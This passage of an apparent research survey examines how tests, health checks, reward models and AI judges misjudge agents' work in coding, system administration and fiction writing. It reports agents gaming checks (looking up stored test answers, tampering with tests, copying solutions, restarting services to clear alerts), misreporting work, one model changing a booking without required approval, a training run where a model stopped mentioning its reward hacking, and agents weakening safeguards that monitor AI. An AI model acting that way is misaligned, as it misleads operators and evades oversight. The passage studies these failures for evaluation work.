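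These attacks measure what the tests allow, rather than what a model does when it is trying to solve the problem. To study ordinary work, Rajan examined patches that had passed their tests and that developers had used to train an open coding agent. Of the 873 patches Rajan ran alongside the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different answer from the fix on a case in the problem report. AI reviewers judged most of these differences harmless, such as a change in ordering or formatting, but called 6.9% of the 873 patches wrong. One of the wrong patches removed the checks for encrypted connections and signatures from a login service. No person labelled these cases, and with a second AI reviewer's verdicts the estimate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%.

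Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) got a higher figure in *SWE-ABS* by writing stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. Their tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. At the low end, Rajan confirmed 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing ones on the leaderboard of DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, and regards that as a lower bound. The results probably differ because the tests varied in quality and the audits required different amounts of proof.

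Stronger tests can also reject correct work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points to *SWE-ABS* as an example. Before their main evaluation, the *SWE-ABS* researchers found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch, and they revised or removed those tests.

Tests may reject correct patches even more often than they accept wrong ones. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks in the training collection SWE-Gym and concluded that 48% of them (1,091) had tests that could reject a correct patch. For each suspect test, an AI agent had to write a patch that followed the instructions but differed from the reference patch in the relevant detail. According to OpenAI, the problem arises because the tests come from real projects, where programmers wrote them to check one specific change.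 A programmer on the project may know from a long discussion which function name or error message to use, but a model that gets only the problem report has to guess.

Adding tests automatically is risky because the new tests may reject correct programs. When Rajan had an AI model write tests to block cheats, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result rejected the reference fix. Running each new test on a known correct program catches many of these mistakes, but the test may still reject a different correct program.

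### What maintainers would accept

A patch must do more than pass the tests to be used. An open-source project's *maintainers* decide which patches to merge, or accept into the project's code, and they also care whether other programmers can read and change the code.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared whether AI-written code passes tests with whether it is ready to use. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but even code that worked often needed more tests, documentation or tidying before anyone could use it.

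In the newer and larger comparison, from March 2026, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainers' review than under the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

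The share of patches that were wrong may be less than half. Maintainers rejected some because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, errors that the tests missed. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as wordy code or a disregard for the project's conventions, but a patch with those faults can still produce the right output every time. Review is also a noisy measure, since the maintainers turned down nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted.

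METR doesn't interpret the gap as a fixed limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models. The gap also seemed to be widening over time, but that trend was weak, and it was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

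The tests rarely rejected valid patches here. Maintainers reviewed a small set of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark had found far more overly strict tests, but it covered 138 tasks chosen because models gave inconsistent results on them, so its rate doesn't describe the whole benchmark.

### The gap in larger programs

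The human-written patches in METR's SWE-bench sample changed only about 17 lines on average. Agents now also write whole programs, which are too long for most operators to read, so tests become the main evidence that the program works.

In *SpecBench*, Bingchen Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). The agents could see and run tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features without adding requirements. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would do both in one query. The difference between the two pass rates measures how far the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

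Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the size of the program. But for every tenfold increase in program size, the gap between their pass rates on visible and hidden tests grew by about 27 percentage points at the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed (the paper's abstract gives 28). The largest gap on programs under 10,000 lines was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden one.

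The gap widens with program size, but size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Larger programs also had fewer visible tests for their size. The smaller programs averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or about ten tests per thousand lines, while the largest group averaged 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests, or about one per thousand. The study therefore can't separate the effect of program size from the effect of thinner testing.

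Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference a "reward hacking gap", but it includes unintentional failures to make features work together. Two features can each work alone but fail together because they change the same data, and testing each one separately won't reveal the problem. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which suggests that some of the problem is lack of skill. Spending more time revising the program didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

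### Cheating on tests

Some programs in *SpecBench* exploited the tests. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the test programs and looked up the stored answers, which is the simplest form of reward hacking. An agent may also tamper with the tests or with the software that reports their results, or it may copy a published solution. Copying is hard to detect from the result alone, because the code can be correct.

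Cheating can also inflate scores considerably. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a leading model that copied reference solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those successes held up once the researchers blocked access to the site. They also removed old project history that contained the fixes and made the checker undo any edits an agent makes to the tests. Even after these changes, which took 404 hours of engineers' time, Rajan's attacker found a way to cheat on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

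A test-based reward can't distinguish a cheat from an honest mistake, so a lookup table and the median function with its missing sort both receive full marks. But forgetting to sort helps a model on only a few badly tested exercises, while learning to look for the expected answers could help it on any task where it can find them. This difference is a reason not to extend Zhang's reassuring result, which involved varied and apparently honest errors, to models that cheat deliberately.

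Long tasks give agents more opportunities to cheat. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) found at least one attempt on 15 of the 20 very long tasks it audited. The attempts used 5% to 45% as much text as honest work on the same task. None earned a reward, which suggests that careful checkers can block cheating even when agents have hours to look for a weakness.

Another reason to prevent cheating is that it can spread to other behaviour. Developers can penalise it, but a penalty can also teach a model to hide it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

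Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacking increased as much as those features did, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

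In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although the affected run was small and not part of any model that Google released. A developer who had judged the penalty by reading the affected run's reasoning would have concluded that it was working. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

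## System administration: working now and working later

System administration means keeping computers and their services running by installing software, setting permissions, making backups and repairing whatever breaks. Large companies call much of it *site reliability engineering*. Like programming, it gives an agent fast, automatic feedback. But most of that feedback describes the system at a single moment, and the operator also needs the system to work next month.

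### Repairing a full disk

Take the web server with the full disk. Suppose the disk holds 100 GB, and a programmer has left a debugging setting on, which makes the application write 2 GB of messages to its logs every day. Once the disk is full, the application can't save anything and every page shows an error. An agent finds 40 GB of old logs, deletes them and restarts the application. The site is back within a minute, and the usual signals all look good:

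| Signal | What it measures | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| **Exit code** | Whether a command finished without an error (0 means success) | 0 |
| **Service status** | Whether the application is running | Running |
| **Health check** | Whether a test request gets a normal reply | Normal reply |
| **Log** | Events and errors that the application records | No new errors |
| **Alert** | Whether a measurement has passed a limit, such as a disk more than 90% full | Cleared, with the disk 60% full |

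These results are all accurate, but the debugging setting is still on, so the disk will be full again in 20 days. The deleted files also included the record of who had logged in and when, which the company would need to investigate a break-in.

A better repair would turn the setting off, delete only the debugging messages and limit how long the server keeps new ones. It would produce the same five results, so an operator who looks only at those can't tell the two repairs apart. Measuring the free space twice, an hour apart, would help, because the faulty application writes about 83 MB in that time. Noticing the missing login records is harder, since somebody has to know beforehand which files the server must keep.

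Training on these signals could make the worse repair more common. Suppose the health check is the reward and the model makes 16 attempts. Eight delete the logs, and all eight get the site working. The other eight look for the cause, which is harder, and only five of them finish in time. DeepSeek's formula gives each success an advantage of +0.48 and each failure −2.08. The attempts that delete logs average +0.48, while those that look for the cause average −0.48. A careful repair that works gets the same reward as a careless one, but careful attempts fail more often, so training makes the model less likely to try them.

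### Faults that appear later

Many other faults pass the same checks. A nightly backup can finish with exit code 0 for a year while copying an empty folder, and nobody finds out until they need to restore something. If a web server can't read a file, an agent can clear the error by letting every account read and change that file. The site then works, but an intruder who gets into any account can edit the file. On Linux, an administrator can start a service without setting it to start automatically, so it won't come back after the next reboot, which may be months away. A server that handles ordinary traffic may fail on the busiest day of the year.

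An operator can test for all of these today by restoring the backup to a spare machine, trying to change the file from an account that shouldn't be able to, rebooting a copy of the server, and sending the copy as much simulated traffic as the real server gets on its busiest day. These tests take more effort than a health check, and somebody has to think of each one, but they can avoid much of the delay in operations feedback.

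### Tests of the final state

Terminal-Bench is a standard benchmark for agents that work by typing commands. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes its 89 hand-made tasks, which cover areas such as system administration, security and data science. Each task has an instruction, a container (a sealed environment that behaves like a separate computer), a set of tests and a reference solution.

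The tests check the state in which the agent leaves the container. *MetaPI* (2026), which builds on the benchmark, explains that the tests are added to the container only after the agent finishes, so the agent can't read them. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. If the tests time out or give no verdict, *MetaPI* counts that as an evaluation error, not a failure by the agent.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 36 of the benchmark's tasks, using the benchmark's own basic agent program. The model solved 21 (58.3%). OpenAI has since built stronger models, so this result is a baseline, not the current best.

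Such a test can reward removing the cause only if the cause leaves a trace in the container and the test's author thought to look for it. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes the tests in an earlier version as checking the final files or a program's behaviour. In the full-disk example, a test that only requested the home page would pass the agent that deleted the logs, but one that also looked for the login records and inspected the debugging setting would fail it.

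### Deliberately breaking a running system

In *fault injection*, a benchmark breaks a running system in a known way, so there is a right answer for both the cause and the repair. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems built this way, using working copies of applications such as a social network and a hotel-booking site. The faults range from a wrong network port to a damaged part of a disk. The benchmark can also add noise, meaning brief, unrelated disturbances that clear up on their own.

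The agent first submits a written diagnosis. A language model grades it using nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and how far its effects reach. The pass mark is seven out of nine. Its grades matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. The agent then tries to repair the system, and a program checks whether the injected fault is gone and the system is healthy, using measures such as the share of users' requests that succeed.

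These are the results without noise. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, while Stratus is an agent designed for this kind of work.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Repaired when the diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 54.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 34.6% |
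| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 61.5% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 21.7% |

Newer models may well do better, but the last column matters regardless of the overall scores. It implies that, depending on the agent, between 16% and 32% of successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. In some cases the agent noticed that the failure persisted and revised its ideas. Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. In other cases the agent matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy without understanding the cause. Every repair still had to pass a check on the fault itself, so *SREGym* rewards removing the cause, and its combined score also requires the agent to explain it.

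An agent can more easily pass two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, with a superficial repair. Clark and colleagues report that an agent can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems with a loop that keeps restarting parts of the application, which clears the alert but leaves the defect in place. In both benchmarks, the agent can also find the program that injects the fault and switch it off. AIOpsLab scores detecting, locating, explaining and repairing a problem separately, so an agent can get credit for a repair without finding the cause.

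*SREGym* includes 34 problems from these benchmarks, and Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.8% of its runs on them. On 13 problems with new kinds of failure, it did so in 28.2% of runs. The size of that drop is uncertain. Claude Code scored 48.7% on the same 13 problems with noise added to make them harder, so chance probably had a large effect.

Some of the new failures return after an apparent recovery. In one, the hotel-booking site allows each internal request 50 milliseconds and up to 30 retries. When the site is handling 3,000 requests a second, a brief shortage of processor time makes many of them time out together. The retries then overload the system and keep it down after the shortage has passed. A single check during a pause in the failure could wrongly indicate a recovery, so Clark and colleagues recommend checks that keep observing the system. No agent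 identified both interacting causes in failures of this type.

*SREGym* gives an agent 30 minutes, so a disk that takes 20 days to refill would look repaired. A benchmark designer could make the disk refill sooner by having the application write its logs much faster, but would first have to anticipate this failure.

### Checking records instead of reports

Agents also describe their own work, and operators often read the description instead of inspecting the system. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) tested agents on customer-service tasks at Microsoft and scored them on the records the agents left behind. One agent told a traveller that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the field for special requests was empty.

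In another task, a traveller wanted to change a $1,450 hotel booking, and company policy allowed the change only after a manager's approval. The open model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It refunded money, marked the support ticket as solved and told the traveller that the change was done. The *ThinkingBox* check failed all 15 attempts because its designers had included the approval rule, but a check only on whether the traveller got the new room would have passed them.

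Kundu and Milletari then used the same kind of check as a training reward. After 50 steps on tasks from outside the benchmark, the model left the booking alone in all 20 attempts. The number of benchmark tasks it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107 out of 507. That standard is demanding, since an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of 20 successes in a row, but it suits operations, where the same job comes up every day. The model still failed at least one attempt on 79% of the tasks, and all the results come from a test environment.

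### Rewards from a screenshot

Some agents use ordinary desktop programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Many of these programs leave no record that a simple test can use, so Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) used a model as the checker in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*. The model received the instruction and the final screenshot, and its output, 1 for done or 0 for not done, was the reward.

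They measured this judge's errors on tasks kept out of training. On Linux it passed about 25% of the failed attempts and rejected about 52% of the successful ones. Youden's J is the rate at which a judge passes successful attempts minus the rate at which it passes failed ones, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a judge whose verdicts carry no information scores 0. This judge scored only about 0.23.

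To correct for the errors, they replaced the verdict $\tilde{r}$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-}$$

Here $e_-$ is the false-positive rate, $e_+$ is the false-negative rate, and the denominator is Youden's J. On Linux, a pass becomes a reward of about +3.3 and a fail about −1.1. Over many attempts, successful ones then average 1 and failed ones average 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

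Sumyk and Kosovan trained a separate model for each operating system and measured the share of benchmark tasks it completed:

| | Before training | Trained on raw verdicts | Trained on corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| Linux | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

Even the raw verdicts helped, which fits the idea that training can still work with a poor checker if it passes correct results more often than wrong ones. It is less clear why the correction helped. It can't identify which passes were mistakes, and within one operating system it rescales and shifts every reward by the same amounts, so a false pass still gets the same reward as a real one. DeepSeek's formula would cancel the correction completely, because it compares each attempt with the mean and spread of its group. Sumyk and Kosovan used a different training method,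 but they acknowledge that a change of this kind makes no difference to such methods "in expectation", although the scale of the rewards can matter in practice. The extra gain may therefore come from larger rewards rather than better information.

An average error rate also doesn't show which errors the judge makes consistently. If an agent deletes the logs and reloads the site, the final screenshot will show a working page, and a judge that sees only that screenshot has no basis for failing the agent. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that the judge's error rates may differ by task type and change as the agent learns.

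### What an agent can't undo

A developer can give an agent a fresh container for every attempt, so an agent that destroys the login records in training is not penalized unless a test checks for them. On a live server, the next attempt starts with whatever damage the last one did. Clark and colleagues credit Stratus's high repair rate to its ability to undo a failed repair and try again. An agent can undo a changed setting, but not an email that has already gone out or the loss of a file that nobody backed up.

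An agent can also damage the systems people use to monitor it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an incident report from 20 October 2026, in which OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If an agent did this and reported that nothing had changed, an operator who read only the agent's report would be misled. Comparing the safeguards' current settings with a saved copy could expose the change.

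Such a comparison has to happen soon, though. If an agent turns off a logging system, turning it back on doesn't recover the events that went unrecorded, just as freeing disk space doesn't bring back the login records.

One precaution is to let an agent work freely on a copy of the system but require it to ask before changing the live one. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic, in which its model Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Asking first lets the engineer prevent some irreversible mistakes, but if the engineer sees only the results of quick checks, a fault that those checks miss will probably get through.

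### OpenAI's success rates by type of task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete different kinds of work inside the company without human help. According to EconoTimes, two of the estimates for 1 August to 18 October were 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs trained models and serves them to users.

Neither EconoTimes nor The Rundown AI reports OpenAI linking this gap to how easily people can check the work, and checkability doesn't explain it well. A programmer can easily test serving code by running it, timing it and comparing its output with the old code's. But a problem that an agent misses in a training run may be discovered days later or never. If quick checks were all that mattered, agents would probably do better at writing serving code than at catching problems in training runs.

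A simpler explanation is that watching a training run for known signs of trouble may take less skill than writing fast, reliable code for specialised chips. The two success rates may also mean different things. If 90 of 100 training runs are healthy, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 90% of the time but misses every unhealthy run. A comparable shortcut is harder to find for serving code, because code that does nothing fails when someone runs it.

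## Creative writing: learning from readers' preferences

A computer can check parts of a story, although no error message will show that the story is dull. Suppose an operator asks for a ghost story of about 1,000 words, set in London in 1941, told in the first person and ending on a line of dialogue. A program can count the words and check whether the last line is in quotation marks. Checking the facts takes some knowledge. A lit street lamp, for example, would be a mistake because wartime London was blacked out. Checking continuity takes close reading and sometimes judgement, because a character who dies and later reappears would be an error in most stories but could be the ghost in this one.

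A story can pass all these checks and still be dull. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) collected creative writing from 20 language models. Automatic screening for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies and clear departures from the prompt removed only about 15% of the texts. Human judges scored the rest anywhere from "formulaic" to good enough to publish.

### Opinion as evidence and opinion as part of quality

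A story is gripping, moving or funny partly because of its effect on readers, so their responses are part of what makes it good, as well as evidence that it is good. If ten people laugh at a joke, nobody can later discover that it didn't amuse them. Programmers' approval of code, however, is evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on them. If ten programmers approve the month-first date function, all ten are wrong, and the error will appear when the function reads an invoice dated 3 April.

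The early reception of *Moby-Dick* shows why this is only part of the answer. Herman Melville's novel sold poorly after it came out in 1851, and many reviewers disliked it, yet by the 1920s critics were calling it a masterpiece. If quality were whatever current readers prefer, the book would have improved while its text stayed the same. Some early readers were also misled by a faulty copy. The first London edition left out the epilogue, which explains how the narrator survives, and some British reviewers complained that a dead man couldn't have told the story. But the missing epilogue doesn't explain why other reviewers disliked the long digressions about whales, which many later readers loved. The early readers may have overlooked something, or tastes may have changed, and no test can settle which.

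Experts and the public can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a panel of novelists prefers a quiet, ambiguous ending to the ghost story, while most of a magazine's subscribers prefer a twist. The novelists may have seen that twist many times, which is a reason to trust their judgment of its originality, but the subscribers know which ending they enjoyed. Nobody can fully answer which ending is better until someone decides who the story is for. The magazine's editor can decide that, much as the operator with the invoices could decide the date format.

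This limits what more feedback can achieve. Adding testers makes it more likely that someone will find out whether a function works. Asking a thousand readers shows precisely what those readers like, but a different thousand may like something else.

### A benchmark that tries to isolate taste

Ying and colleagues wanted to know whether reward models recognise good writing or only the absence of mistakes. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs of texts (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese) in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals. They built it in four steps:

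1. Two creative-writing instructors outlined the tasks. A language model expanded the outlines, and the instructors corrected the results.
2. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every task.
3. Automatic screening removed responses with objective faults.
4. Trained annotators scored the remaining responses from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too far apart.

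The matching was not perfect. In English, the lengths of the preferred texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones. The scoring guide also allowed a low score for awkward word choice or for using the wrong language, so some objective faults may have remained. Such faults should make the better text easier to identify, but most of the reward models still did badly. The table shows how often each one gave the preferred text the higher score.

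| Reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs only a score** | | |
| AceMath-7B | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| **Writes out its reasoning first** | | |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The four standard models, which output only a score, averaged 52.7%, where chance is 50%. By comparison, reward models reach 95% on objective tasks in RewardBench, an older benchmark that emphasises safety, factual errors and following instructions. Ying and colleagues conclude that preference training mostly teaches reward models to detect errors.

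The average includes AceMath, which was designed to score mathematics and shouldn't be expected to judge poetry. AceMath's English results also match Skywork-Gemma's exactly in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Without AceMath, the average is still only 53.6%. The clearest exception to the conclusion is RM-Mistral, which scored 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs, far above chance.

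The paper's headline figure of 81.8% for models that reason before judging comes from one model in one language. The three such models average 64.6% across both languages, so the fair gap from 52.7% is about 12 points, not 29. Reasoning might well help, because a model can first work out what matters in a eulogy or a comic monologue. But these models also differ from the standard ones in their training, and the benchmark can't separate the two causes.

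Other results from the same benchmark count against reasoning as the main cause. Ying and colleagues also asked 14 general-purpose language models to pick the better text, and the models averaged 53.9%. Those that reason before answering had no consistent advantage. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% on the English pairs, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason first, scored 68.7%. The unusual success of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B may therefore have more to do with how its developers trained it than with its reasoning.

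A reward model that is right on 52.7% of such pairs does little better than chance, so it provides very little information about style. A policy trained against it will mostly learn whatever else affects the score, such as correctness or length.

### How far judges agree

Human readers often agree with each other much more than half the time, which makes these results more surprising. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators compared stories that a small model wrote before and after extra training. All three made the same choice in 70.8% of comparisons, which implies that any two of them agreed about 80% of the time on average. If they had chosen independently, with the same overall preference for the trained model, all three would have agreed only about 38% of the time.

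Motwani and colleagues also cite earlier work in which expert judges of creative writing had an agreement score (kappa) of about 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When people choose between two equally popular options, a score of 0.6 means they agree 80% of the time.

Language models do worse at matching professionals' preferences. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had professional screenwriters choose the better story in over 4,000 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each pair twice, once with the stories in each order. Both of its answers matched the screenwriters' choice in only about 1,400 pairs, compared with about 1,000 expected from random answers. A reward model trained partly on the screenwriters' choices matched their preferences in 68% of 500 separate pairs.

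Crowd workers can differ sharply from experts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied news summaries rather than fiction, using a similar agreement score. Crowd workers scored −0.39 with the experts on fluency, which means they disagreed more than chance would predict. They also gave a summary nearly the same rating for fluency, coherence, consistency and relevance, while the experts distinguished between these criteria. Two language models also had negative scores with the experts on fluency, −0.42 and −0.11, but scored 0.48 to 0.64 on the other three criteria.

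Some of this disagreement may come from how the model judges report a score. Haldar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict the experts' fluency ratings from the judges' internal activity. Agreement rose to 0.56 for one judge and 0.60 for the other, so the judges held useful information that their stated scores didn't reflect. The instructions may also have distorted their scores, because they called for text with no formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case.

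Agreement rates vary between studies, probably in large part because some studies compare texts that are more alike than others. Readers can easily agree when one story is muddled and the other is clear, but when both are polished, the choice depends more on taste. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar the texts were.

### Why training on average preference makes stories alike

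Even a perfect model of average preference can make a policy's stories too similar. Suppose 60% of readers prefer the ghost story with a twist and 40% prefer the quiet ending. By the formula that links scores to choices, a reward model that predicts this correctly scores the twist about 0.41 higher. If training then finds the best trade-off between reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model, the ratio of twists to quiet endings becomes

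$$\frac{\pi(\text{twist})}{\pi(\text{quiet})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{twist})}{\pi_0(\text{quiet})} \times e^{0.41/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities, $\pi$ gives the trained model's, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the original model wrote each ending half the time. The trained model writes the twist 60% of the time with a weight of 1, in line with readers' tastes, and about 98% of the time with a weight of 0.1.

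Suppose 60% of readers prefer a story with a twist. If every story has one, 60% of readers get the ending they prefer. If the model randomly writes a twist 60% of the time, only 52% do. Training for average preference therefore favours uniformity, even though 40% of readers almost never get the ending they want.

Language models produce strikingly similar outputs. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) mention in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that 59% of the stories in one dataset written by GPT-4 begin with "Once upon a time". They trace the problem to the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word. Most of the probability goes to a few acceptable words, while many others rank far lower, mixed with words that make no sense. Choosing words more freely therefore adds nonsense along with variety, but choosing cautiously excludes some acceptable words at every step, and the losses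 multiply. If a rule keeps 80% of the acceptable continuations at each of ten steps, only about 11% of the acceptable texts remain.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues cite earlier work that found less variety in heavily post-trained models, but they don't isolate preference training as the cause. Motwani and colleagues give more direct evidence that training against a fixed standard reduces variety. They measured *entropy*, which is higher when a model spreads its choices over more possible words. After training against a fixed rubric, their model had 73% of its original entropy. It also repeated phrases more often and sometimes inserted foreign words into its stories.

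### Rubrics and how models exploit them

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes a rubric from a question and a reference answer, labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives it a weight. This method suits questions with definite content, where an essential criterion might be that the answer identifies option A. For the ghost story, "ends on a line of dialogue" is a similarly definite criterion, but "the ending is moving" still depends on the judging model's opinion.

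A rubric can also omit something the operator asked for or add something the operator didn't want. Dash, Clavier and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in *Soft-SVeRL*, using instructions that a program could check exactly, such as required formats. They trained models using only rubric scores from another language model, then tested them with the program. With the same judge throughout, test scores were 75.1% with rubrics written by the untrained starting model, 82.4% with rubrics written by DeepSeek's R1, and 85.9% with the true list of requirements. For fiction, nobody has such a list to compare a rubric against.

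Dash and colleagues also let a model grade its own answers during training. It became too lenient, and in the simplest version its test score fell by about 19 points over 400 steps.

When Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write fiction using a fixed rubric, the rubric score rose steadily, but the stories eventually stopped improving relative to the original model's. When they trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the score on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

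Their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps. It also replaces absolute scores with comparisons:

1. The policy writes eight stories for the same prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of stories on each criterion in use.
3. A story's score on a criterion is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.
4. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward, and the older ones share the other half equally.

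Suppose there are three criteria, and a story wins six of its seven comparisons on the newest criterion, two of seven on another, and three of seven on the last. The newest criterion has a weight of 0.5 and the other two have 0.25 each, so the story's reward is 0.5 × 6/7 + 0.25 × 2/7 + 0.25 × 3/7, or about 0.61.

A model can learn from an earlier copy of itself because it can often recognise a better story than it usually writes. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having models choose the best of several of their own stories. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories to be better than single attempts, by a margin that grew with the number of stories to choose from.

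GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric with absolute scores. Most of the gain came from comparing pairs during training. Training with pairwise comparisons but without the changing rubric reached 69.6%, while training with the changing rubric and absolute scores reached 55.7%.

On health questions, by contrast, the changing rubric with absolute scores improved results by 13.4%, close to the full method's 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that the health criteria were easier to verify. A judge can meaningfully score whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects without seeing another answer, but can more easily judge whether a plot is clear with a second story to compare.

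A weakness of pairwise judging is that some story wins even when all eight are bad. If the judge consistently prefers ornate descriptions, the most ornate story will tend to win. Adding new criteria makes that preference harder to exploit, but the same judge still applies all of them.

### Turning preferences into quiz questions

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turns preference data into multiple-choice questions that a program can check. The researchers showed the model two responses in random order, one already labelled as preferred, and asked which was better. The program then checked whether the model chose the preferred response. This check is exact, but it verifies only that the model can predict the label. If annotators tended to prefer longer responses, a model could score well by choosing the longer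 one.

Recognising good writing is also different from producing it. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on these questions, its responses became very short. They fixed this by adding a small amount of ordinary reward-model training. The combined method scored 3.29 points higher on average than training with the reward model alone, across seven benchmarks that included creative writing, general chat and following instructions.

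### Comparing stories with existing texts

Another approach compares the policy's output with a good example. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model extract keywords from a reference text. A program then checks whether the new text uses the same keywords in the same order. Suppose the reference keywords are "lighthouse", "storm", "letter" and "brother", and the new text uses "storm", "lighthouse" and "letter", in that order. The new text scores 0.5, because at most two of the four keywords, such as "storm" and "letter", appear in the reference order. Other short programs check features such as length and formatting.

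On five instruction-following benchmarks, none of which tests fiction, a small model trained this way averaged 31.1, compared with 28.8 for one trained with a reward model. For fiction, the method could reject an excellent story because its events differ from those in the reference, and reward a bad one that uses the right words in the right order.

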